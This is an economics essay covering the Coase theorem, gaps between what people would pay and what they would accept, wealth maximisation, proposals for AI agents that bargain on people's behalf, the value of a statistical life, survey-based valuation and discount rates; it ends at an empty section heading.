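Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that economists who followed Pigou had misdescribed harms such as factory smoke. They asked how to restrain the factory that hurts its neighbours, but restraining the factory hurts its owner. Coase called this "a problem of a reciprocal nature", in which the aim is to avoid the more serious harm. People who can bargain may work out which harm is more serious without an official's help.

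In *AI at Your Side*, Galiani explains the argument with a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. Each steer does 100 dollars of damage. Suppose that five steers, added one at a time, would earn the rancher 180, 150, 120, 80 and 40 dollars. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, a fourth steer would cost more than it earns, so the herd stops at three. If the rancher doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer 90 dollars to have the fourth steer removed and 60 for the fifth, and both of them gain. The farmer won't buy out the third steer, because it earns the rancher more than the damage it does. The herd again ends at three, as it does in Galiani's version, but the farmer is 450 dollars poorer than if the rancher had to pay.

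This result is called the *Coase theorem*. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people reach the same efficient outcome whoever holds the right. The theorem works well for the rancher and the farmer because both care only about profit, and the farmer values 100 dollars of profit at 100 dollars whether or not the law protects it. But the value people put on sleep does depend on whether the law protects it.

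### The bar and the neighbour

A bar would gain 600 dollars a month by playing music after midnight. The neighbour upstairs would pay at most 300 dollars a month for quiet, but if they already had a right to quiet, they would want at least 1,000 dollars a month to give it up.

| | Bar has a right to play | Neighbour has a right to quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Least the holder would accept | $600 | $1,000 |
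| Most the other side would offer | $300 | $600 |
| Result | Music | Quiet |

No deal is possible in either column, so whoever starts with the right keeps it. Both results are efficient because the person who wants a change can't offer enough to compensate the other. Even with free bargaining and every number in the table, the planner can't determine whether the bar should play.

The outcome in both columns would be quiet if the bar stood to gain only 200 dollars, and music if it stood to gain 1,200. When the gain is between 300 and 1,000 dollars, the outcome depends on who holds the entitlement.

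Pigou's tax has the same problem. An official who measures the harm by what the neighbour would pay to stop the noise will charge the bar 300 dollars, and the bar will play its music, but one who measures it by what the neighbour would accept to put up with the noise will charge 1,000 dollars, and the bar will close its doors at midnight. Choosing between the two measures therefore affects the noise in the same way as choosing who holds the right.

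### How large is the gap?

The ratio in this example, a little over three to one, is typical. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tuncel and Hammitt, 2014) combined studies that measured both amounts for the same good. On average, people wanted 3.28 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The ratio was about 5 for health and safety and above 6 for environmental goods. It was smaller for ordinary private goods, for which a planner is least likely to need a survey. For healthcare alone, later research found a ratio of about 1.9 among people whose two answers were both above zero, and a considerably higher ratio when those who answered zero were included.

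Economists disagree about the cause. One explanation is income: people can't pay more than they have, but there is no limit to what they can ask. We can check how much this explains for the neighbour. Suppose their well-being is the logarithm of the money they have to spend, w, plus a fixed amount if the night is quiet. If P is the most they would pay and A the least they would accept, then

1/P − 1/A = 1/w.

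With P = 300 and A = 1,000, w is about 429 dollars a month, so income alone could explain the gap if the neighbour were very poor. A neighbour with 3,000 dollars a month who would pay 300 for quiet should accept about 333 to give it up, which the bar could easily afford.

Another explanation is that some things have no good substitute. If double glazing at 350 dollars a month kept out all the noise, the neighbour would sell the right to quiet for anything above 350. No purchase can replace a church or a river in this way, so the amount people would accept to lose one can be far higher than the amount they would pay to keep it. This fits the high ratios for environmental goods.

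Psychologists and behavioural economists favour the *endowment effect*, in which people value something more once they own it, perhaps because losses hurt more than equal gains please. The evidence that loss aversion causes the effect is mixed. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* reports four surveys in which 4,000 American adults priced lotteries for real money. People again asked more to sell a lottery than they would pay to buy it, but the gap had little to do with how much they disliked risking a loss.

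Some researchers suspect that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices arises because people misunderstand the task, or because sellers ask what they think is the market price while buyers look for a bargain. Tuncel and Hammitt found smaller gaps among people with experience of trading the good, and in studies that gave people a reason to answer honestly, which suggests that confusion accounts for part of the gap. But hypothetical questions and other weak methods did not explain all of it.

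In the lottery surveys, the amounts that people would pay and accept were also at best weakly correlated. So a planner that knows what each household would pay for quiet can't multiply by 3.28 to find out what that household would accept. It would have to ask the households again, and then decide which answer to use.

### A test that approves a change and its reversal

In the bar example, a change in either direction fails the Kaldor–Hicks test. Scitovsky's reversal is the opposite problem, in which a change and its undoing both pass.

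Suppose Asha has two garden plots and Ben has one parking space. Both would rather have one of each than two of the same. The council considers turning one of Asha's plots into a second parking space for Ben. The change passes, because Ben could give Asha a parking space. Asha would then have one of each, which she prefers to two plots, and Ben would still have one space.

The council makes the change, but Ben gives Asha nothing. Asha now has one plot and Ben has two spaces. Next year the council considers turning a parking space back into a plot for Asha. This passes too, because Asha could give Ben the new plot. Ben would then have one of each, which is better than two spaces, and Asha would still have one plot. If Asha keeps the new plot instead, the council is back where it started, even though both changes counted as improvements.

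The cycle arises only if nobody is actually compensated. If Ben had actually given Asha the space, the change would have been a Pareto improvement, and no series of Pareto improvements can lead back to its starting point. Scitovsky's own solution was to approve a change only if reversing it would fail the test. This rule can't settle Asha and Ben's case, because both the change and its reversal pass.

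Choi (2023), in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, traces the reversal to differences between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and mentions loss aversion as a reason to expect them. But loss aversion doesn't seem to explain the reversal. If people want more to give something up than they would pay for it, fewer changes pass in either direction. A planner would then keep existing arrangements too often, but it wouldn't switch back and forth between them.

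### Does efficiency need a starting point?

The legal scholars Neil Buchanan and Michael Dorf argue that the problem is more basic than a flawed test, because economists can judge whether a law is efficient only by taking some set of property rights as given, and those rights are themselves laws. For example, they say that sport-utility vehicles exist as a class in the United States mainly because of fuel rules from the 1980s, so it makes no sense to ask how many of them would be efficient. Dorf on Law's *We Can Have a Fairer, More Prosperous World* (2020) calls efficiency "deeply empty" and rejects even the reply that some things are obviously inefficient.

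Choi answers that the Pareto and Kaldor–Hicks tests don't require a privileged starting point. They compare how well off people are in two complete worlds, each with its own laws. To test a world without sport-utility vehicles, we don't have to know which world is natural. Any compensation can consist of whatever goods exist in the world we are considering.

Choi concedes more about *wealth maximisation*, which adds up what people would pay or accept in money. Prices depend on who owns what. In a more unequal society, Rolls-Royces might cost more and Toyotas less, so we can't simply compare the total wealth of two societies in dollars. The legal scholar Duncan Kennedy showed that bids also depend on ownership, using the example of two people in a desert with one life-saving glass of water. Whoever owns the glass won't sell it at any price, so wealth maximisation leaves it with that person.

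Choi's solution is to ask smaller questions. A road safety agency considering a device to stop cars from rolling over can hold all other laws fixed, including the ones that made these cars popular, and compare the device's costs and benefits. This gives a definite answer, though it may be a poor guide to welfare.

This is a good defence of most cost–benefit analysis, but it doesn't help when the right itself is in question. We can describe the bar's two worlds completely, one with music and one with quiet, and compare them coherently, but the comparison favours whichever world we start from. Choi accepts that many policies can be efficient at once and that choosing among them requires another standard, such as welfare.

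Choi also argues that Liscow's account of bias towards the rich contains its own baseline. A law that makes arsonists pay for what they burn protects rich people more because they own more. It is therefore rich-biased by Liscow's definition, though most people would call it neutral. In 2017 the average American taxpayer in the top tenth also paid about 190 times as much federal income tax as the average one in the bottom half. A new national park might benefit the rich more and still leave poor people better off, because they would pay so little of the cost. That is a fair point about federal spending, but it doesn't apply to the poor districts in the earlier parks example, which paid the same tax as the rich ones.

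### Who owns a person's labour?

The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner once proposed that courts should maximise wealth for its own sake when they decide who has which rights. Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, denied that more wealth is better in itself. In Dworkin's earlier example, giving the poor man's book to the rich man adds a dollar to society's wealth. Dworkin saw nothing good in that dollar if it made nobody's life better and treated the poor man unfairly.

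Posner thought the principle could assign even the first rights, including a person's right to their own labour. If a stranger owned that right, the worker would usually buy it, so the law can avoid the need for a sale by giving it to the worker at the start. Dworkin objected that the argument is circular, because what people would pay for the right depends on whether they already have it.

Suppose a free worker produces 50,000 dollars a year and needs 15,000 to live on. They could pay up to 35,000 a year for their freedom. An owner who could get 45,000 dollars of work a year out of the same worker, and spent the same 15,000 on their keep, would make 30,000. The worker can therefore buy the right back, as Posner expected, but they will pay at least 30,000 dollars a year for life, which they would have kept if they had held the right from the start.

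Suppose the owner can force the worker to work longer hours and produce 55,000 dollars. The owner makes 40,000 and won't sell the right to the worker's labour for 35,000. If the worker had held that right from the start, they might have refused even 200,000 dollars a year to live under someone else's orders. So the right stays wherever the law first puts it, like the right to play music. Wealth maximisation would justify either freedom or slavery, depending on which the society began with.

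Before anyone has any rights, nobody owns anything to bid with, so an auction of all rights at once can't start until somebody hands out budgets, as Dworkin's imaginary auctioneer did with clamshells. Dworkin made those budgets equal because of his view of fairness.

In the same year, Posner replied to Dworkin and another critic, Anthony Kronman, in *The Value of Wealth*. According to Choi, Posner eventually conceded that wealth maximisation is only a practical means to welfare. This answers the charge that it makes wealth valuable in itself. But a planner that treats wealth as a means to welfare needs a prior view about welfare to justify giving workers the right to their own labour, and it could reach the same conclusion without any bids.

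### Krier's bargaining agents

Most disputes over noise and fumes never reach bargaining. Finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them would cost more than the deal is worth, so governments make a general rule instead. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, thinks AI could change this. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity, he imagines that everybody has an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them all day.

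If your child has asthma, your agent announces a high price for diesel lorries to use your street. A delivery company's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route and chooses instantly. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, all the agents drop their prices, perhaps below zero, because their users want the neighbour to get through. In a London district that closed its roads to through traffic at certain times, taxis could pay to cut through instead. Your agent would also take into account that you can put up with loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday.

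Krier applies the same method to harms that people now handle with taxes and bans. A health insurer's agent might offer you a lower premium if you let your own agent discourage you from buying sugary food, and a drinks company might respond with a discount on something healthier. Ten thousand residents of a poor district could instantly form a coalition and name a single price for a factory's extra emissions. A billionaire who wanted a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access.

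Buildings are harder, because a developer may need many people's consent and any one of them can hold out for a very high price. Krier suggests that homeowners pool their demands. Each would privately report the least they would accept, and software would combine the reports into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. People who keep naming very high prices would lose voting weight or pay a tax on the amounts they claim. Homeowners who block a project would also have to compensate anyone the decision harms, such as tenants who face higher rents.

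For what Krier calls community values, agents would negotiate with equal voting weight for each person, rather than letting the highest bidder decide. The state would still enforce contracts, define basic rights and forbid some things outright. Krier doesn't think anyone should bargain over a recipe for a deadly pathogen.

### The rights behind the agents

Krier's example assumes that residents have a right to clean air, so the lorry's operator pays the residents of your street. If the operator had a right to pollute instead, your agent would pay the operator to keep the lorry away. Krier accepts this and calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". Krier also grants that a poor farmer might sell the right to pollute at a low price because they need the cash, and that people demand more to give up a right they already have than they would pay to acquire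 it.

Suppose two streets each have 50 households, all with equally vulnerable lungs, and residents' right to clean air means a haulage company must pay them for each lorry that passes. Each household wants 2 dollars per lorry on the rich street, which is the shortest route, and 40 cents on the poor street. The rich street would cost the company 100 dollars per lorry. The poor street costs 20 dollars in fees and, say, 15 in extra fuel and time, so the lorries go that way. If the company had the right to drive anywhere, the lorries would probably still use the poor street, because the rich street could outbid it to keep them away, but the poor street would get nothing. The right to clean air gives the poor street's residents 20 dollars per lorry, which is more than poor homeowners got under Liscow's efficient smoke rule, but it doesn't give them cleaner air.

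Krier would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic politics change them. That is sensible for a city, where people have already planned their lives around existing law. But an optimiser that relies on the resulting prices takes part of its answer to "how much does quiet matter?" from old court decisions, and if those courts favoured mill owners over their neighbours, the prices will reflect that.

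Someone must also decide which questions go to a vote. Suppose 60 residents would each pay 5 dollars for late music and 40 would each pay 20 dollars to prevent it. A vote would allow the music, but bidding would prevent it, because its opponents would pay 800 dollars in total and its supporters only 300. Krier says agents can switch between the two methods depending on the issue, but the essay isn't consistent about which issues suit which method. It gives neighbourhood character as an example of an issue to settle by equal votes, and later treats an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood as "a simple matter of economics".

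The charge for blocking a project also affects rights. Suppose homeowners would want 3 million dollars to accept a tower, but would pay only 1 million to prevent it. If blocking it costs tenants elsewhere 2 million, and the homeowners must reimburse them, the homeowners will let the tower go ahead. They formally hold a veto, but must buy the view as if it belonged to someone else. There may be good reasons to favour the tenants, but those are reasons for giving the tenants the right, and the agents can't supply them.

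### Would the agents tell the truth?

Krier says that honesty is the best strategy in a pooled offer, because asking for too much can prevent the deal and everyone receives the same price. This isn't true if every owner must agree. Suppose nine owners would accept 10,000 dollars each, the tenth would accept 30,000, and the developer would pay up to 500,000 in total. The common price must be at least 30,000 to satisfy the tenth owner, so honest reports produce a total offer of 300,000 dollars. If the tenth owner reports 45,000 instead, the offer rises to 450,000, the developer still accepts, and every owner gets 15,000 more.

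A common price can also prevent good deals even when everyone is honest. If the developer would pay at most 200,000 dollars, a price of 300,000 prevents the deal, even though the owners' true minimums total only 120,000. If the city required only nine of the ten owners to agree, the tenth could no longer set the price but would also lose the right to refuse.

Faster negotiation can't remove this problem entirely. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. They proved that if it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without money from outside. Both sides have a reason to misstate what the deal is worth to them, and making messages easier to send doesn't remove that reason.

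The tax on claimed values is meant to make exaggeration costly. Krier bases it on a proposal named after the economist Arnold Harberger. In the usual version, owners declare a price for their property, pay tax on it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Let v be the least an owner would really accept, p the price they declare, t the yearly tax rate and Q(p) the chance that someone buys at that price within the year. The owner's expected gain is

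(p − v)Q(p) − tp.

Declaring one dollar more changes this by Q(p) + (p − v)Q′(p) − t, where Q′(p) is the rate at which the chance of a sale changes as the price rises. At the honest price, p = v, the middle term disappears, so honesty is best only if the tax rate t equals Q(v), the chance of a sale at that price. If the rate is lower, owners declare too much, and if it is higher, they declare too little. The right rate will vary from one home to another, and the city would have to estimate it.

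Even a well-chosen tax rate is hard on people who value their homes far above the market price. Suppose the rate is 2%, and a nurse wouldn't sell a house with a market price of 400,000 dollars for less than 900,000. Declaring 900,000 would cost the nurse 18,000 dollars a year in tax, while declaring the market price would cost 8,000 but risk a forced sale. A rich family could easily pay the extra 10,000. The tax therefore lets wealth affect who can keep their home, which a right to stay would have prevented.

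### Better agents for richer people

A skilled agent may matter less than it seems when both sides know what a deal is worth to each of them. If a bar would give up its music for 200 dollars and a neighbour would pay 300, a skilled agent can move the price within that range, but the music stops either way. When the amounts are private, a better agent can also find out more about the other side or bluff more convincingly, and some deals will fail.

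Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, consider how unequal the agents would be. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so good agents could become cheap and common. But if an agent performs better with more computing power, people may pay more for it when more is at stake, at least until the extra computing stops helping. A free agent might also depend on advertising, or belong to the platform where the bargaining takes place and steer its users towards outcomes that benefit the platform. If residents relied on a delivery company's free agent to bargain with that company over fumes, the agent might favour the company.

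*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) provides some experimental evidence of inequality between agents. Zhu and colleagues let language models negotiate consumer purchases as buyers and sellers. Some models got considerably better deals for their users than others, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. A buyer can usually walk away from a purchase, but a family can't easily avoid the air on its street, so a weak agent could do more damage in negotiations over air quality.

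Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than yours, and expects the same of agents. In the meantime, governments could provide basic agents, as they provide public defenders, or give people credits for computing power. Krier would make the credits generous for healthcare and democratic decisions but not for parking disputes. Someone would again have to decide which disputes matter. Krier sees this problem and suggests giving everyone a basic allowance to spend as they like. That avoids ranking the disputes, but someone must still choose the size of the allowance.

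A reader objected in the comments at Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, that some obstacles to bargaining are useful because overcoming them shows how much people care. A resident who sits through three council meetings to oppose a depot shows a strength of feeling that an agent's automatic complaint would not. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar effect in hiring, where employers struggle to find the right candidate when AI makes applications almost effortless to write and they receive too many.

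Easier bargaining would also make it easier to profit from threats and false claims. If the company has the right to make noise, its agent could announce a 3 a.m. delivery schedule that the company never intended to run, then charge the neighbours for cancelling it. If the neighbours have the right to quiet, people who sleep soundly could claim to be light sleepers and demand payment for every lorry. The city could limit empty threats by letting companies charge only for giving up deliveries they would have made. It could limit false claims by paying every household the same amount for noise, but then the light sleepers would get too little.

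## What replaces a price where there is no market?

Krier's agents can price a passing lorry because everyone on the street can name a figure. For many things people care about, nobody can name a figure or has a reason to name an honest one. The planner then needs a shadow price, which somebody has to estimate from people's behaviour or survey answers.

### Why some markets are missing

Clean air is a *public good* because one household's breathing leaves as much for everyone else, and nobody can exclude a household that hasn't paid. Suppose a filter for the depot costs 20,000 dollars, and 1,000 households would each pay 50 dollars for it. The filter is worth 50,000 dollars to them in total, but each has a reason to let the others pay, since a household that pays nothing gets the same air. People who buy bread all face the same price and choose how much to buy, whereas everyone gets the same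 amount of clean air, however much they value it. The planner therefore has to add up what all the households would pay, because no market produces that total.

Unpaid work is missing for a different reason: nobody sells it. A parent who looks after a toddler at home adds nothing to GDP. If two neighbours swapped toddlers and paid each other 30,000 dollars a year, GDP would rise by 60,000 dollars, but the children would get the same amount of care. A planner that maximised the market value of output would have a reason to arrange such swaps. Statisticians who want to include the work have to choose a wage for it. If the parent is a lawyer, the same hour of care might be worth 15 dollars at a childminder's rate or 90 dollars at the rate the parent could have earned elsewhere.

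Hens and people who will be alive in 2126 can't bid for anything today. Like the pupils near the rail yard, they affect prices only through what other people will pay. Korinek's shoppers create a market for eggs from humanely raised hens, but if the hens suffered twice as much without the shoppers knowing, the price would stay the same.

Some risks have no price because nobody can insure them. If 10,000 houses each have an independent 1% chance of burning down in a year, an insurer can expect about 100 fires and will rarely face more than 130. If instead there is a 1% chance that one flood destroys all 10,000, the average loss is the same, but the insurer would need enough money to rebuild every house. It may refuse to sell cover at any premium the owners could afford. The planner then has no premium to use as a price for the risk, even though the owners would pay to reduce it.

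Climate change combines several of these problems. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, listed health, biodiversity and historical heritage among the effects that market prices do not capture, and noted that future generations bear many of them.

### Leaving something out makes it worth zero

Suppose a planner scores each option by

S = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + v₃x₃ + …,

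where each x is the amount of some effect and each v is the money value of one unit of it. Leaving an effect out of the sum gives exactly the same score as setting its v to zero. If one lorry route costs 10,000 dollars a year and another costs 10,001, and the cheaper one causes five more asthma attacks at the school, a planner whose sum omits asthma will take the cheaper route. It would do the same if there were fifty more attacks.

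A human official might read about the asthma in a footnote and choose the other route anyway. An optimiser that works only from the score can't do this, so it treats anything we have not valued as worthless.

### Reading values from wages and house prices

*Revealed preference* methods use a market in which people trade the missing good as part of something else. Nobody sells quiet or workplace safety by itself, but people buy houses on quiet streets and choose between safer and riskier jobs.

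To estimate the value of quiet from house prices, an analyst compares sale prices on quiet and noisy streets, after allowing for size, condition and anything else that affects price. Suppose similar houses cost 400,000 dollars on a quiet street and 388,000 on a noisy one. The analyst has to decide that noise explains the 12,000-dollar difference, and not the better school near the quiet street. Turning that difference into a yearly value requires an interest rate. At 3% the quiet is worth 360 dollars a year, and at 7% it is worth 840.

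The method for wages is similar. In its simplest form, the analyst fits an equation such as

yearly pay = a + b × (yearly risk of death) + c × (other features of the job and the worker),

where b is the extra pay that goes with extra risk. If b is 10 million dollars, workers in otherwise similar jobs earn 1,000 dollars more for each additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) describes what can go wrong. Workers may misjudge the danger, or may know their own workplace better than the statistics do. Some studies reduce the problem of comparing different people by following workers who change jobs.

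Purchases are harder to interpret. Someone who buys a 50-dollar bicycle helmet values the safety at 50 dollars or more, but the sale doesn't show how much more. Seat belts come with the car, so researchers have to put a price on the few seconds it takes to fasten one and the discomfort of wearing it.

### The value of a statistical life

Agencies use these studies to estimate the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay 100 dollars to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. They would pay 10 million dollars in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is therefore

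100 ÷ (1/100,000) = 10,000,000 dollars.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, stress that the 10-million-dollar figure measures what people would pay for a small cut in risk and is not the value of a human life. It doesn't imply that anyone should agree to die for that sum, and hardly anyone would. It also stops making sense for large risks. At the same rate, escaping a 10% chance of death would be worth 1 million dollars, which someone earning 50,000 dollars a year can't pay.

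When American officials began to put a dollar value on safety in the 1960s and 1970s, they used the victim's expected earnings. By that measure, saving a pensioner or an unpaid parent was worth nothing. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current official figure as 14.2 million dollars for analyses with a base year of 2025.

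That number depends on several choices. In 2013 the US Department of Transportation followed a panel of economists who recommended using only recent wage studies based on a complete count of deaths at work. The department found 15 such studies and averaged nine of them, which gave 9.1 million dollars in 2012 money. It rejected two because their estimates, about 22 and 36 million dollars, were "implausibly high". Including them would have raised the average to about 12.7 million. An analyst who rejects a value of life as implausible must already have some idea of what is plausible. This is true even if the two studies were flawed, as they may well have been, and one acknowledged that its estimates were very high.

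The department uses one figure for everyone, whatever their age or income, because its safety rules usually affect a broad cross-section of people and for "other policy reasons". Bar-Gill's analysis supports a common value for safety, at least when other people pay. However, the department also raises the figure each year as real incomes grow, so the 2025 figure is higher, for rich and poor Americans alike, than it would be if real incomes had stayed at their 2012 level.

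### The dispute over lives in poor countries

In 1995, to compare the damage from global warming with the cost of preventing it, David Pearce and other economists working for the IPCC put a dollar value on human lives. According to New Scientist's *Global row over value of human life* (1995), they based the values on willingness to pay and arrived at $1.5 million per life in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones.

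At a meeting in Geneva that July, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work "contained errors" (India Environment Portal, *Choppy weather at climate meet*, 1995). Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to the British prime minister, called the calculations "ludicrous" (The Independent, 1995). Pearce suggested that the IPCC could resolve the dispute by removing the chapter. Times Higher Education reported that the summary was instead reworded to say that the economists would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally. Pearce maintained that the critics did not understand the method.

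Valuing every life equally can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that warming would kill 1,000 people in rich countries and 9,000 in poor ones, and that preventing it would cost 3 billion dollars. If a life is valued at 1.5 million dollars in rich countries and 100,000 in poor ones, the deaths count for 2.4 billion, so prevention fails the cost-benefit test. If a fifth of the world's people live in rich countries, the average value is 380,000 dollars. At that value for everyone, the deaths count for 3.8 billion, and prevention passes. The IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages* later described this approach. But valuing lives equally doesn't settle which value to use. If prevention cost 5 billion dollars, it would fail at the world average and pass if everyone's life were valued at 1.5 million.

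Pearce was right that the numbers described what people would pay, and they can be useful for some decisions. The World Bank's *The Value of Statistical Life in the Context of Road Safety* (2025) still scales the value with national income. Its formulas give about $50,000 where income per person is $1,000, and about $5.4 million where it is $80,000. Sunstein's argument about the health plan supports using the lower figure when a poor country spends its own taxes on safer roads.

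Climate change is different because the people at risk are mostly not the people who would pay. Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, describes greenhouse gas emissions as an injustice in which mostly rich people benefit by harming mostly poor people. If the victims have a right not to be harmed, the relevant amount is what they would accept as compensation. A poor farmer's inability to pay for protection is not evidence that the farmer would accept little.

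### Asking people directly

Some losses don't show up in what people buy or sell. A person in Ohio may care about sea otters in Alaska without travelling to see them, so economists who want to value the otters have to ask people directly. In a *stated preference* survey, they describe a good, propose a way of paying for it and ask people what they would choose.

The best-known use of a survey in place of a market price followed the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez, which spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. For the state of Alaska, the economist Richard Carson and colleagues surveyed 1,043 people across the United States. Interviewers described a plan to escort tankers so that no similar spill would happen for ten years, then asked whether the person would vote for it if it cost their household a one-time tax of 10, 30, 60 or 120 dollars. They followed up with a higher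 or lower amount. The median household would pay about 31 dollars. Multiplying by roughly 91 million households gave 2.8 billion dollars. Exxon paid 900 million dollars to settle the governments' civil claims.

The total depended on using the median, which is the highest tax that would win a majority. Surplus depends on the average, which is higher because some people would pay a great deal. When Carson's team reanalysed the data in 2003, they put the average at at least about 54 dollars, or 4.9 billion in total. The survey also asked what people would pay to prevent a spill. If the public already had a right to a clean coast, as one could argue, it should have asked what they would accept as compensation, which is usually far more for environmental goods.

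After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, another team that included Carson ran a larger national survey. They told some respondents about a smaller set of harms, including oiled marshes and dead birds, and told others about a larger set that added harm to dolphins, deep-water corals and other wildlife. On average, households would pay 136 dollars to prevent the smaller set and 153 dollars to prevent the larger one. Multiplying 153 dollars by about 113 million households gave a total of 17.2 billion dollars. BP's settlement included up to 8.8 billion dollars for damage to natural resources.

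### Does the answer grow with the good?

The two Deepwater Horizon amounts were meant to test whether people would pay more to prevent more harm. An earlier survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, funded by Exxon, had failed this test. The researchers asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was 80 dollars to save 2,000 birds, 78 dollars for 20,000 and 88 dollars for 200,000. A planner that used the first answer would value a bird at 4 cents per household, about 90 times as much as a planner that used the last.

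Defenders of surveys blamed the design, because the questionnaire also described the deaths as shares of all the birds, from far below 1% to about 2%, and people may reasonably have regarded all three losses as small. But the problem also appears in safety surveys. The US Department of Transportation reports that these have not consistently produced amounts that rise in proportion to the risk, even though it assumes that they should when it uses its own value of a statistical life.

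In 2012 the economist Jerry Hausman (who is not the philosopher Daniel Hausman) argued that the method had gone from dubious to "hopeless". He complained that people overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands, that willingness to pay and willingness to accept are too far apart, and that answers don't respond properly to the size of the good. He proposed a stricter test of consistency:

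WTP(A) + WTP(B, once A is paid for) = WTP(A and B together),

where WTP is willingness to pay. If people would pay 60 dollars to clean one lake, and then 55 to clean a second, they should pay 115 for both. Someone who offers only 70 for the pair may have been paying mostly for the feeling of supporting a good cause.

Carson replied in the same journal that most studies that vary the size of the good do find higher values for more of it, and that surveys are a practical option when no price exists. He and his colleagues had also compared survey results with estimates from behaviour, using 616 comparisons from 83 studies. The surveys gave values about 11% lower on average, which is good evidence against the claim that surveys always exaggerate. But researchers can make this comparison only for things like fishing trips, where they can also estimate value from what people do, so it can't confirm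 a value for otters that nobody visits.

Hausman would rely on experts and legislators instead of surveys. They could judge more consistently than respondents who have considered the question for half an hour, but they would be making the value judgement themselves. Carson's evidence seems strong enough to rule out a value of zero for the Alaskan coast, though it is much weaker support for choosing 2.8 billion dollars over 4.9 billion.

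Language models could make such surveys much cheaper. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) gave a model detailed information about members of an American survey panel and asked it to answer as each of them would. Over 19 studies, the correlation between a person's answers and the model's was only about 0.2. Benjamin Maier and colleagues (2025) had more success with 57 surveys about personal care products. They let models answer in words and then converted the words into ratings, which matched people's average interest in the products about 90% as well as a repeat of the human survey would have.

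Newer models may do better, and they may be more useful for averages than for individuals. Averages are enough to value an oil spill. But Maier and colleagues compared models' answers about familiar kinds of products with human surveys. For the otters, researchers could check a model only against the kind of survey that Hausman and Carson disagree about, so a planner that polled simulated residents would need some other reason to believe their answers.

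### What a harm in a hundred years is worth today

Once a harm has a money value, the planner has to compare it with costs that arise at other times. Analysts do this by *discounting*:

value today = future value ÷ (1 + r)^t,

where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years. At 7%, as OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* illustrates, a cost of 200 million dollars next year counts as 187 million now. OIRA is the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Over a year the choice of rate matters little, but over a century it can matter more than anything else in the analysis.

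| Default rate in US guidance | In force | $1 million of harm in 100 years counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Until 1992 | $73 |
| 7% | 1992–2003 | $1,150 |
| 3% and 7% | 2003–2023, and again since 2025 | $52,000 and $1,150 |
| 2%, lower for the distant future | 2023–2025 | At least $138,000 |

Cordes (2026) writes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the discount rate fell from 10% to 7% in 1992, and Graham describes the change in 2003. Under the 2023 guidance, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the rate gradually fell to 1.1% for effects after 2164. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that the Trump administration then restored the 2003 rates.

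One side would take the discount rate from markets. According to a page from the American Economic Association, the return on long-term government debt, after inflation, is a good measure because people can earn it almost without risk in a widely traded market. Using it respects how people trade money now for money later. Ignoring market returns could also leave future people poorer. At a return of 7%, 1,150 dollars invested today would grow to about a million in 100 years, so a planner that spends 50,000 dollars to prevent a million dollars of harm a century from now could have left future people much richer by investing the money.

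That argument works only if somebody actually invests the money, leaves it alone for a century and gives it to the people who are harmed. Otherwise the argument is the Kaldor–Hicks test again, applied to losers who are not yet born. Money also can't compensate for some harms. If a planner discounts deaths in the same way, at 7% one death today counts for as much as 868 deaths 100 years from now. Letting the value of life rise with incomes would reduce this ratio, but it would still be large.

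The other side starts from ethics. The usual formula is

r = δ + εg,

where g is the growth rate of incomes, ε is the elasticity that also determines distributional weights, and δ is the rate at which the planner discounts people's well-being merely because they live later. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set δ close to zero because he saw no moral reason to favour people for being born earlier. With ε at 1 and growth of 1.3%, this gave a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, another economist, chose δ = 1.5% and ε = 2 so that the rate would match market returns of about 5.5%. A million dollars of harm in 100 years counts as 249,000 dollars at Stern's rate and 4,700 at Nordhaus's.

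Even a planner that prefers markets has to choose which market to follow. According to the American Action Forum, the US discount rate of 3% represents how people trade the present against the future, while the 7% rate is the average pre-tax return on private capital. Blomquist (2024), who collected reviewers' comments on the 2023 guidance, warned that some people face rates much higher than the 1.7% in the draft. The 20% a family might pay on credit card debt is also a market rate.

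In the *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget on the proposed draft*, James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that agencies "concealed the normative nature of the discounting decision" by using market data. He seems right. Bond prices reflect how living people value their own future income and perhaps their children's. They can't show how much weight a planner should give to strangers who will be born in 2100 and can't trade bonds today.

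### The EPA stops putting money on clean air

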